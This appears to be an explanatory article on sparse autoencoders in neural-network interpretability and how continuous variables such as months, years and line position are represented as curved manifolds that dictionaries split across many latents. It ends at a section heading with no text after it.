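# Continuous variables and sparse features in neural network interpretability

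## Sparse coding and the variables that do not fit it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of it studies activations. An activation is the vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a layer produces for each token of text (a word or part of one) or patch of an image, and later layers compute from it. People can seldom interpret the individual numbers, so sparse dictionary learning aims to break the activation into parts they can interpret. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers then look for a property of the input that goes with each direction, such as the text being in Korean or the sentence mentioning a bridge.

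Dates, temperatures, colors and places fit sparse coding badly. A sentence either mentions a bridge or does not, but a date can take many values, and the value is what matters. When researchers train dictionaries on real networks, they often find such a variable spread over many units, each covering a small range of its values. Some think this reasonably describes how a network stores a quantity. Others blame the method, because it makes an assumption about features that does not hold for continuous variables. That assumption is older than language models and began as a claim about photographs.

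### From photographs to language models

The claim dates from 1996, when Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described a patch of a natural image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small fixed templates. They conjectured that images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few templates from a large set are enough for any one patch. For a general data vector x, the model is

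x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + noise, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero.

The directions dᵢ stay the same for all the data, while the coefficients zᵢ change from one patch to the next. Both are unknown in advance, so Olshausen and Field searched for them by minimizing the squared error between each patch and its reconstruction, plus a constant times the sum of S(zᵢ), where S penalizes spreading activity over many coefficients. They tried −e^(−z²), log(1 + z²) and |z| for S and got similar results. On artificial images mixed from known components, the procedure recovered the components, even where these overlapped. On photographs, it achieved their goal of producing templates much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex.

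Olshausen and Field's follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. This is the case that matters most for neural networks. Many different sets of coefficients then add up to the same x, and the preference for few non-zero coefficients determines which set is used.

Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, put the model into the language of probability. Let the noise be Gaussian, and let each coefficient come independently from a Laplacian distribution, P(z) ∝ e^(−θ|z|), which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The most probable coefficients for a given x are then the ones that minimize

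(λ/2)‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + θ Σ|zᵢ|,

where λ is larger the smaller the noise. The penalty on the right comes straight from the assumed distribution. Lewicki and Olshausen describe a coefficient as rarely active and, when it is active, as taking a value along a continuum. So sparse coding never excluded continuous quantities. It has room for one kind of them, an amount along a fixed direction.

Two decades later, interpretability researchers had reason to think that activations might look like this too. Single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed an explanation, called superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents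 more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions not quite perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at the same time.

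Their demonstration used very small networks and artificial data. Each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

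If real networks do this, then undoing it is the same problem Olshausen and Field worked on, with activations in place of photographs. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried it on toy data. In a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, they reported that a small autoencoder with a penalty on Σ|zᵢ| recovered the artificial features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

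Two papers made more progress in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. It explicitly assumes that each activation is a sparse linear combination of unknown "ground truth" vectors, and that a good dictionary has an entry close to each of them. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They decided against stronger algorithms partly because of scale, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot access.

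This is good evidence that many features fit the model, but much weaker evidence that all of them do. The experimenters gave each toy feature a single direction, so recovering those features shows only that the method works where its assumption holds. On real activations, Cunningham and colleagues scored each unit by how well a written description of it predicts its activity. Their units scored higher than single neurons and several older decompositions in the early layers, but barely higher in the last one. One of the first five units in one dictionary has a machine-written description that begins with the number "5". This unit may simply represent the digit as a symbol, but it could also be one piece of a continuous numerical variable that the dictionary has split across several units.

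### The sparse autoencoder and its penalties

The tool in these papers is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one layer to encode and one to decode:

z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W, adds an offset b and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the usual name for a unit of an SAE. A latent has an activity level zᵢ, which is never negative, and a fixed decoder direction dᵢ, usually of length one. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, together with a constant c. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize, on average over a large collection of activations,

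L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z),

where S measures how far z is from sparse and λ sets how much that counts. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, compare the common ways of getting a sparse z.

Both 2023 papers used the L1 penalty, S(z) = Σ zᵢ. It is easy to train with, because a small change in any active latent changes the penalty. But it penalizes how strongly a latent is active as well as whether it is active. Suppose an activation is exactly a·d, where d is the unit-length direction of one latent. Minimizing (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the SAE always underestimates the strength, an effect practitioners call shrinkage.

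The L0 penalty is the number of non-zero entries in z, regardless of their size. Because this count changes in jumps, it gives training no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues address this by learning a threshold for each latent. The latent is off when the encoder's value is below the threshold, and above it the value passes through unchanged. To adjust the threshold, they use examples whose values fall close to it to estimate how a small change in the threshold would affect the average loss.

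TopK uses no sparsity penalty. It keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so every activation is represented by at most K latents, whatever the activation contains.

TopK and the learned threshold both separate deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how active it is, while L1 mixes the two. But every version of S depends only on how many latents are active or how strongly, not on which ones. The penalty therefore doesn't reflect that a latent for March is more closely related to a latent for April than to one for Korean.

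### Presence and value

Sparse coding makes two assumptions that people often conflate. The first is that a feature is absent from most inputs. The second is that a feature, when present, contributes one fixed direction and can vary only in strength.

Dates are rare enough for sparse coding, since most tokens have nothing to do with any date. But when a date does come up, the network has to represent which date it is, and 3 March is not a stronger or weaker version of 9 October. A variable's presence is whether it applies to an input at all, and its value is which of its possible values it takes when it does. The sparse-coding model represents presence and strength, but it can represent value only if strength encodes it.

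Definitions in the field tend to hide the gap. *Position* (2025), an essay on what SAEs are good for, calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. By that standard the date of an event is either many features or not an interpretable one. In Lewicki and Olshausen's Laplacian, too, a single curve governs both how often a coefficient is near zero and how large it gets, although other priors treat presence and value separately. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write down a more general model that keeps them apart. In slightly different letters it is

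x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, with P(fᵢ ≠ 0) far below 1.

Here each fᵢ is a list of kᵢ numbers instead of a single number, and the matrix Vᵢ assigns a direction to each number in the list. A feature is present when fᵢ is nonzero, and its value is the position of fᵢ in its kᵢ-dimensional space. When every kᵢ is 1, this reduces to the ordinary model.

Elhage and colleagues promised an appendix on features of this kind but never published it, as their co-author Chris Olah admitted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that their paper's definition of a linear representation had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they add together and scale. He considers mathematical linearity the much deeper claim, and expects most interpretability work to carry over with little change if one-dimensionality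 fails. A feature with many values can still be linear in this sense, provided that scaling its vector changes only how intensely the feature is present. Each value then has its own ray from zero, and changing the value rotates the vector from one ray to another.

### The month of the year in three encodings

The month makes a convenient example, because it has only twelve values and everyone knows which ones are neighbors.

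Suppose a network represents the months, numbered 1 to 12, along one direction d, so that month m has the activation m·d. A single latent can reconstruct this, and the encoding fits the sparse-coding model exactly. But December is eleven steps from January, although one follows the other, and January is close to zero, where inputs without a month lie. The vector's length encodes the month, so it can't also encode how strongly the month is present. A half-strength December and a full-strength June are both 6d. A neuron in the next layer that applies a threshold to this direction can select the months after June but not the winter months, which are at both ends of the range.

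If each month has its own unit vector and all twelve are perpendicular, a sparse dictionary can represent the months very well, with one latent on and the other eleven off. But every pair of months is then the same distance apart, √2. March is as far from April as from September, and nothing that a later layer learns about the March direction carries over to April. The directions therefore don't encode the seasons or the order of the months, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

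The remaining option is a circle. Take two perpendicular directions u and v and go around by 30 degrees a month:

x = r·(cos(30°·m)·u + sin(30°·m)·v)

Months k steps apart lie at a distance of 2r·sin(15°·k), so December is as close to January as any month is to the next. A single threshold can now pick out winter, because December, January and February sit together on one side of the plane. The length r can represent strength. However, the separate coordinates lose their meaning. The coordinate along u is highest in December, lowest in June, and zero in both March and September.

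| Encoding | January to February | January to July | January to December | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, steps of length 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Twelve on/off directions of length 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 12 |
| Circle of radius 1 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.52 | 2 |

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, found circles in language models. That does not settle how best to describe them, because the on/off encoding and the circle are closer than they appear in the table. Sparse coding does not require the directions in a dictionary to be perpendicular. If we tilt the twelve month directions toward their neighbors until they all lie in one plane, evenly spaced, the on/off encoding becomes the circle. It still has twelve latents, with one active for each month. Olah makes the same point more generally, describing a linear feature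 with many values as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. The same activations then have two correct descriptions, and much of the disagreement about SAEs is over which one to prefer.

### Shapes and dimensions

Continuous variables have different shapes. Years and temperatures form an open line, while months and hues form a circle. Places on a map form a surface, as do colors if one counts lightness as well as hue.

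Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They wrote template sentences that differed mainly in an age, a temperature, a weekday or a color, recorded the activations at layer 19, and plotted them along their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The weekdays formed a ring, and the colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue varying around it. In every plot, nearby points had similar meanings. Bhalla and colleagues call these shapes manifolds, low-dimensional curves or surfaces on which the activations appear to lie, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they use the word partly by convention and partly out of hope.

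Two numbers describe the size of a manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to fix a position on it, which is one for a line or a circle and two for a surface. Its embedding dimension is the number of linear directions needed to contain it, which is one for a straight line through zero, two for a circle, and three for the surface of a globe. The embedding dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. For example, joining the twelve perpendicular month vectors with straight segments, from January through December and back to January, makes a loop. One coordinate gives a date's position on the loop, but the loop extends into all twelve dimensions.

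A manifold's embedding dimension determines how much space it takes to store. In the model of Bhalla and colleagues, superposition begins when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the number of entries in the activation vector.

The kind of variable does not determine how many dimensions its embedding needs. Temperature is an open line, which could fit in one dimension, but if the length of the vector expresses intensity, as in Olah's definition, a change in temperature has to change the vector's direction. The line then bends into an arc that needs at least two dimensions. Olah also suspects that manifolds bend more than their shape requires, because neighboring values have nearly parallel vectors, which are hard to tell apart, and extra folds through further dimensions would separate them. If so, a ring in the first two principal components might be only a projection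 of the full curve, and the remainder that looks like noise might be part of the geometry. Nobody has shown this in general, but the possibility is a reason not to infer too much from two-dimensional plots, including the rings and bowls just described.

An SAE latent's activity can't go below zero, so two latents are not enough to reconstruct a circle centered on zero. It takes three, spaced 120 degrees apart, and no point on the circle needs more than two of them. These three can reconstruct every month and every day in between. Twelve latents, one pointing toward each month, can do so as well, using one active latent for each month and two for the days in between. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has room for either set.

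## What trained dictionaries do with years, weekdays and numbers

Researchers test whether training produces a small set of latents, like the three for the circle of months, or a larger set, like the twelve. They pick a variable, give the network sentences that contain its different values, and record which latents activate for each value.

*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, an early study of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, compares SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest had one weekday latent, active on all seven days. The largest had ten, of which seven responded to a single day each and three responded to every day. As the dictionaries grew, the latents for months split in much the same way.

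Only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for individual years. Most year latents covered a range of years or responded to the starts and ends of decades. In the plane that best separated their directions, the angle still increased with the date. Even latents unrelated to years fell roughly into historical order there, with one for Saddam Hussein before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and one for Donald Trump later still. No single latent represented this timeline, which was visible only in how the directions lay relative to one another.

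### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold, and the circle of months can illustrate all of them.

In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point. If k is the manifold's embedding dimension, there has to be a group S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold,

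where the sum runs only over the latents in S. The group is the same for every value, and the value shows in how active each member is. The set of three does this for the months. Strictly, the definition allows only two latents for a circle, so the limit is better read as approximate.

In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different latents. An example would be twelve latents that each activate for a different month. The number of latents depends on how long the manifold is and how finely they divide it, so two centuries of dates need more latents than two decades do. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings.

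Dilution is messier. Suppose forty latents point in directions all around the circle, and each is active for about four months of the year. Any date then activates about thirteen of them. Dates a week apart share nearly all their active latents, while dates half a year apart share none. Several latents are redundant at every date, yet no small group is enough to represent the whole year. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

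An SAE can reconstruct the months accurately in any of these ways, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one it has found. The ways differ in how easily a person can find the latents that belong together. These latents tend to be active at the same time under compact capture and almost never under shattering, and either pattern is recognizable. Under dilution, some pairs are active together and others exclude each other, which is why Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the real problem for interpretability.

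### Counting the latents

Bhalla and colleagues' main evidence comes from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where an activation has 4,096 entries. They trained SAEs of five designs (L1 penalty, learned threshold, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on activations from 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, and these are also trained to reconstruct the activation. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and every design except L1 had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. They analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations kept out of training. By the figures they list, 16 of the 25 SAEs met that threshold.

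The test variables included the ages, temperatures, weekdays and colors whose shapes had already been plotted, as well as years, places, the formality of a text and the length of a sentence. Each prompt for the year variable was "The date is" followed by one of 199 years. For every variable, the activation was recorded at the last token.

They then asked how many latents it takes to rebuild each manifold. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with the latent whose decoder direction explains the most variance in the manifold's activations, removes the part that this direction explains, and picks the latent that explains the most of what is left. After n steps, it sets all the other latents to zero, decodes, and scores the result with

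R² = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (total squared distance from the mean).

Under compact capture, R² should approach its maximum by the time n reaches the embedding dimension. In Llama, R² kept rising well past that point before leveling off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The published curve averages over variables and designs, so it doesn't show whether some combination came close to compact capture. The greedy procedure also chooses latents by where they point but scores them by how active they are. It can therefore pick a latent that points the right way but contributes little because it is seldom active on these prompts, and it might miss a smaller group. The embedding dimension is also an estimate in a real model. Bhalla and colleagues knew it exactly in their synthetic benchmark, but for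 Llama they rely on the observation that a few principal components describe each manifold well. If Olah is right that manifolds fold through extra dimensions, the true dimension is higher than it appears from the plots, and some of the extra latents are necessary.

An SAE that had shattered the manifold would also show a late plateau, so distinguishing shattering from dilution requires checking which values each latent responds to.

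### Response curves

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activity of each SAE's ten most relevant latents against the year. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves when they draw them for single cells. The curves rose and fell smoothly and overlapped, so several latents were active for the same year, as dilution predicts. In most of the SAEs, some latents followed the last digit of the year and became active every ten years, while others marked the decade.

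A digit latent and a decade latent together specify a year. Ten digit latents and twenty decade latents can distinguish 200 years, which would otherwise take 200 single-year latents. A digit latent responds to years with the same last digit, such as 1967 and 1977, so it does not cover a continuous stretch of the timeline. These years could still be close together in the activations. Bhalla and colleagues describe the shape of the years as a helix, and if it makes one turn per decade, years with the same last digit lie next to each other on successive turns.

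A latent for years ending in 7 may be partly a latent for the token "7". Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7", and the experiment recorded activations at the last token. Tokenization explains the decade latents less easily, because the model has to carry the decade over from the previous token.

The curves were less readable for hue and sentence length, where Bhalla and colleagues report mixed selectivity, a neuroscience term for cells that respond to a combination of things. When they rebuilt the manifolds from more and more latents, straight pieces gradually covered the curve.

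They mapped the weekday activations by taking the first three principal components, sampling points throughout that space, running each point through an SAE and coloring it by its most active latent. The latents divided the space by day of the week, but the shapes of the regions depended on the SAE's design. The TopK regions differed by angle, like slices of a pie, while flat boundaries separated the L1 regions. The encoders probably explain this difference. In an L1 SAE, each latent switches on when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a fixed value, which puts a flat boundary through the space. A TopK SAE ranks the latents against one another, and lengthening an activation vector changes that ranking very little.

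So part of the apparent structure of the week comes from the SAE. The map also gives little information about the space between the days, because the weekday prompts all end in the name of a day and most of the sampled points match no sentence. A dictionary that had learned seven unrelated words might produce a similar map.

This difficulty does not arise for a variable that no word names. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model must track how many characters have passed since the last break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count on curved manifolds, which families of sparse latents divide into steps. They too draw the comparison with place cells.

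T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the study on open models, using SAEs that other groups had published for Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and averaged each latent's activity at every distance from the last line break. Then they ranked the latents by how much that average varied with distance. For many of the top latents, the average rose to a peak and then fell. One in Llama peaked near 62 characters, and one in Gemma near 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top twenty latents were spread over almost the whole line.

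Any word can fall 62 characters into a line, so these latents can't simply be detectors for particular tokens. The count also needs few dimensions, since three principal components held 97% of the variance in Llama's average activations, yet at least twenty latents had peaks spread along the curve. This is the mismatch Bhalla and colleagues measured, but in a different layer and in dictionaries they had not trained. T-Tech did not test how few latents would be enough to capture the count, so these SAEs might still contain a small group that does.

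### Numbers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A similar split between digit and decade appears in arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, adds two-digit numbers. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. The transcoder also has sparse units, in this case 30 million, but it learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that process each token separately), whereas an SAE learns to rebuild an activation. Its units otherwise work much like latents.

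Lindsey and colleagues tested what a latent responds to by running 10,000 addition prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotting its activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. A latent for the approximate size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same when one number goes up by as much as the other goes down. A latent for particular last digits appears as dots spaced ten apart.

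"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that latents for approximate values and latents for last digits work in parallel on 36 + 59. A latent for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into one for a sum near 92. A latent for a second number ending in 9 feeds, through another latent, into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

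The latent for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one astronomical table, it is active where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a list of references, it is active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

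Swapping the digit latents changes the answer in the way their labels predict, so they are unlikely to be mere artifacts of the method. But the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so addition itself favors representing them separately from rough size. The researchers also selected addition because it worked well, and they report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They did not measure how many latents it takes to represent a number, so their results don't show whether the transcoder has shattered or diluted the number line.

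### Different latents, the same shape

Since many sets of latents can cover one manifold, two SAEs may well learn different ones. Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs using optimal transport, which matches the items of two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. They compared the decoder directions, the latents' activity on random text, and the latents' activity on the points of one manifold at a time. The decoder directions matched poorly, and activity on random text matched only slightly better. Activity on individual manifolds matched strongly. Different SAEs divided up a variable differently, but each SAE's latents, taken together, showed much the same pattern of which values are close to each other.

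The match in geometry between SAEs is less surprising than it sounds because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. The differences in decoder directions are more informative, although the comparison included designs quite unlike ordinary SAEs, which made the directions match less closely.

T-Tech tried something similar with the position latents. They projected Llama's average activations onto the space spanned by the selected latents' directions, and the resulting curve nearly matched the original in the first five principal components. Gemma's curve also nearly matched, while GPT-2's showed larger gaps. The close matches show that the space contains the curve, which is easier to achieve than rebuilding the curve from the latents' actual activity.

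Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain why retraining an SAE from a different random start often gives different latents, a known weakness of SAEs. Each run might find a different valid tiling of the same manifold. If so, latents that cover manifolds should change more between runs than latents for all-or-nothing features. Bhalla and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Labels and steering

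They also infer two problems for people who work with latents one at a time. The first concerns labels. Tens of thousands of latents are too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each one from the texts that activate it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where many of the paper's authors work, gives an example from the temperature manifold. One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and another, labeled as being about extreme heat, is active at the other. Each label is right about its part of the scale, but a reader couldn't tell from either one that the scale exists.

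Bhalla and colleagues make the stronger claim that someone who inspects single directions will find no meaning in them or a false one, but they did not test this by scoring labels. T-Tech compared the position latents with their published machine-written descriptions and found that the descriptions often sounded plausible but only partly matched the latents' behavior. T-Tech did not measure how common this is, and position in a line is a hard case because someone reading a short excerpt can't easily see how far along the line a word was. A latent that is active on 1967, 1977 and 1987 should be much easier to label correctly.

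The other drawback is that steering with a latent that points at one part of a curved manifold moves the activation in a straight line, away from the curve. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with one latent pointing at each month. January and April are perpendicular, so adding one unit of the April direction to January gives a vector that points halfway between February and March and is 41% longer than the vector for any real month. Adding more April turns the vector further toward April but makes it even longer. October lies opposite April, so adding one unit of April to it cancels the month altogether.

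This follows from geometry, but measuring how much it disturbs a real network takes an experiment. Bhalla and colleagues ran steering tests, but they moved activations between the average positions of neighboring values instead of pushing along single latents. The swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer, but Lindsey and colleagues removed one latent as they added another. On the circle of months, the same operation moves January exactly to April without leaving the manifold. Earlier studies found that single latents often steer models poorly. Bhalla and colleagues offer curved manifolds as an explanation but did not test it against others.

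## The case for describing a continuous variable as many sparse features

The problems with labels and steering arise when someone reads one latent on its own. A defender of tiling can answer that the whole group of latents describes the variable. Each latent stands for a range of values, and together they divide the variable much as the lines on a ruler divide a length. How finely to divide it is a choice, so two dictionaries with different numbers of latents for the same variable can both be right.

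Suppose an SAE represents each date on the circle of months with only one active latent. With twelve evenly spaced latents, a date halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from each, and the best reconstruction misses it by sin 15°, or 26% of the vector's length. With 36 latents, the worst error is 9%. Both dictionaries describe the same circle, but the larger one does so more finely. If two latents can be active at once, even twelve are enough to reconstruct every date exactly.

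Olah's 2024 notes for Anthropic support describing a continuous variable as many sparse features. Interpretability researchers often train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect a property in a model's activations, or add a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Olah points out that neither practice requires features to be one-dimensional. Someone studying only March still works with one direction, even if March is a point on a circle.

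### Population codes

Brains represent many continuous quantities this way. Neuroscientists call it a population code when a pattern of activity across many cells represents a value and each cell has its own preferred value. Place cells do this for an animal's location. A cell in the primary visual cortex responds to edges at one position and angle, and an auditory neuron responds to a narrow band of sound frequencies. The set of stimuli a cell responds to is called its receptive field. In *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) observe that in all three cases, the cells of one brain area have overlapping receptive fields that tile a low-dimensional manifold.

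A population code can represent a variable's value separately from how strongly the variable is present. If the latents for March and April are equally active, they represent a date halfway between the two. Doubling both activations keeps the date the same but represents it more strongly.

The angle of an edge is continuous, like a date, and the dictionary that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs splits it among many templates. In *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018) describe the templates that sparse coding learns from natural images as a tiling over location, orientation and scale, which they attribute to the ways objects move and turn in the world. In 1996, splitting angle among many templates counted in the method's favor because cells in the visual cortex do the same.

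However, this precedent is weaker than it looks. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells respond as they do, so a dictionary that resembled the cells was a success by definition, whereas interpretability researchers want to know what a network computes. Cells also can't fire at negative rates, which alone rules out some compact codes, such as one cell for the sine of an angle and another for the cosine.

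### When tiling is the best code

Sengupta and colleagues turned this restriction into a theorem. They considered a network that receives input vectors x and produces output vectors y, and asked which outputs best preserve the similarities among the inputs. In one version of the problem, the outputs should maximize

Σ (xₛ·xₜ − α)(yₛ·yₜ), summed over all pairs of inputs s and t,

where no entry of y may be negative and no y may exceed a fixed length. The threshold α separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. When the inner product of two inputs is above α, the sum grows as their outputs become more alike. When it is below α, the best the outputs can do is to have an inner product of zero. Vectors without negative entries achieve this only if no unit is active in both. Each unit therefore tends to be active for inputs that resemble one another and silent for the rest.

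For inputs spread evenly around a circle, Sengupta and colleagues found a solution in which the unit with preferred angle φ has the activity

u(θ) = A·[cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. This is the top of a cosine wave, cut off at an angle ψ on either side of the peak. The other units have the same curve, shifted around the circle. The threshold determines the width. If we apply their equation to the months, α = 0 gives units that are each active for half the year, and raising α to about two thirds narrows this to three months. In this setting the resolution really is a parameter that someone picks.

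If outputs could be negative, the best solution for this family of objectives would be to project the inputs onto their principal components. For the months, this would give two coordinates and no tiling. SAE latents can't be negative either, but that doesn't force narrow tiling, since three broad latents can reconstruct the circle of months. The theorem's tiling also depends on the similarity threshold, which an SAE's training objective doesn't have. The theorem therefore shows that tiling can be optimal for a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that tiling is optimal for reconstruction.

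It also assumes that the manifold is symmetric, so that every point has the same relation to the others. A circle, a sphere and the set of all rotations in space qualify, but a timeline with a first and a last year does not. In numerical tests of less regular cases, Sengupta and colleagues smoothed the outline of a rabbit step by step into a circle, and the units tiled a wide range of the intermediate shapes. Tiling also appeared for 100 photographs of a teapot from different angles and for images of handwritten zeros. When they gathered the points on the circle into four tight clusters, the overlapping units gradually gave way to hard clustering, in which each input belongs to just one group. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) describes the overlapping solution as soft clustering, where an input can belong to several groups to different degrees. *Flexible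 Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) also obtained tilings of rings and rabbit-like outlines, using an algorithm that processes the data as they arrive.

In their numerical optimization, Sengupta and colleagues allowed at least as many units as data points, because too few could produce hard clusters. An SAE trained on hundreds of millions of tokens has far fewer latents than tokens, and those latents must also represent every other feature.

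### Curve detectors

Some artificial networks tile continuous variables before anyone trains a dictionary on them. InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained only to label whole images, has about ten neurons that detect curves, each over a limited range of orientations. Chris Olah and Josh Batson note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) that the network could have used one neuron for a curve's angle, or two for its sine and cosine. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a second family of neurons in InceptionV1, which respond where fine texture meets coarse. Each responds most strongly to certain orientations, and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

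No neuron in the curve family responds well to curves at certain orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the network's early layers and tested the latents on drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to the orientations those neurons miss.

The missing detectors may have been in neurons such as one that responds to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton's SAE decomposed this neuron mainly into two latents for single orientations and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. The maximum activity of the double-curve latent fell and that of the single-orientation latents rose, as expected if the network had stored two curve detectors in superposition.

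So the SAE found more units of a kind the network already had. If tiling came only from dictionary learning, the neurons should not have shown it. But Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic comparison. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that multi-dimensional units explain vision models more compactly. InceptionV1's neurons also pass through a ReLU, so, like brain cells, they have no negative activity. The activations that researchers decompose in language models can usually be negative, so evidence about how neurons divide up a variable may not apply to them.

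*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) found tiling in simpler networks, where every neuron starts with access to the whole input. After training, individual neurons responded to small regions, and these regions tiled the input once there were nearly as many neurons as input dimensions.

Olah and Batson tried to find out why such families form. They took the toy network that compresses sparse features into fewer dimensions and arranged a large number of features around a circle. Each example had a random angle θ and a random strength m. The feature at angle φ then had the value

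m·cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ ℓ·π/2, and zero otherwise.

The smaller ℓ is, the more finely the network has to distinguish nearby angles. Olah and Batson saw a network represent a continuum through discrete units, which they call emergent discretization. They speculate that this may be what researchers mean by "features". But they saw hints that the discretization at the smallest ℓ was a failure of the optimizer, and they ask readers to treat such notes like remarks at a lab meeting.

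### Counting characters in a line

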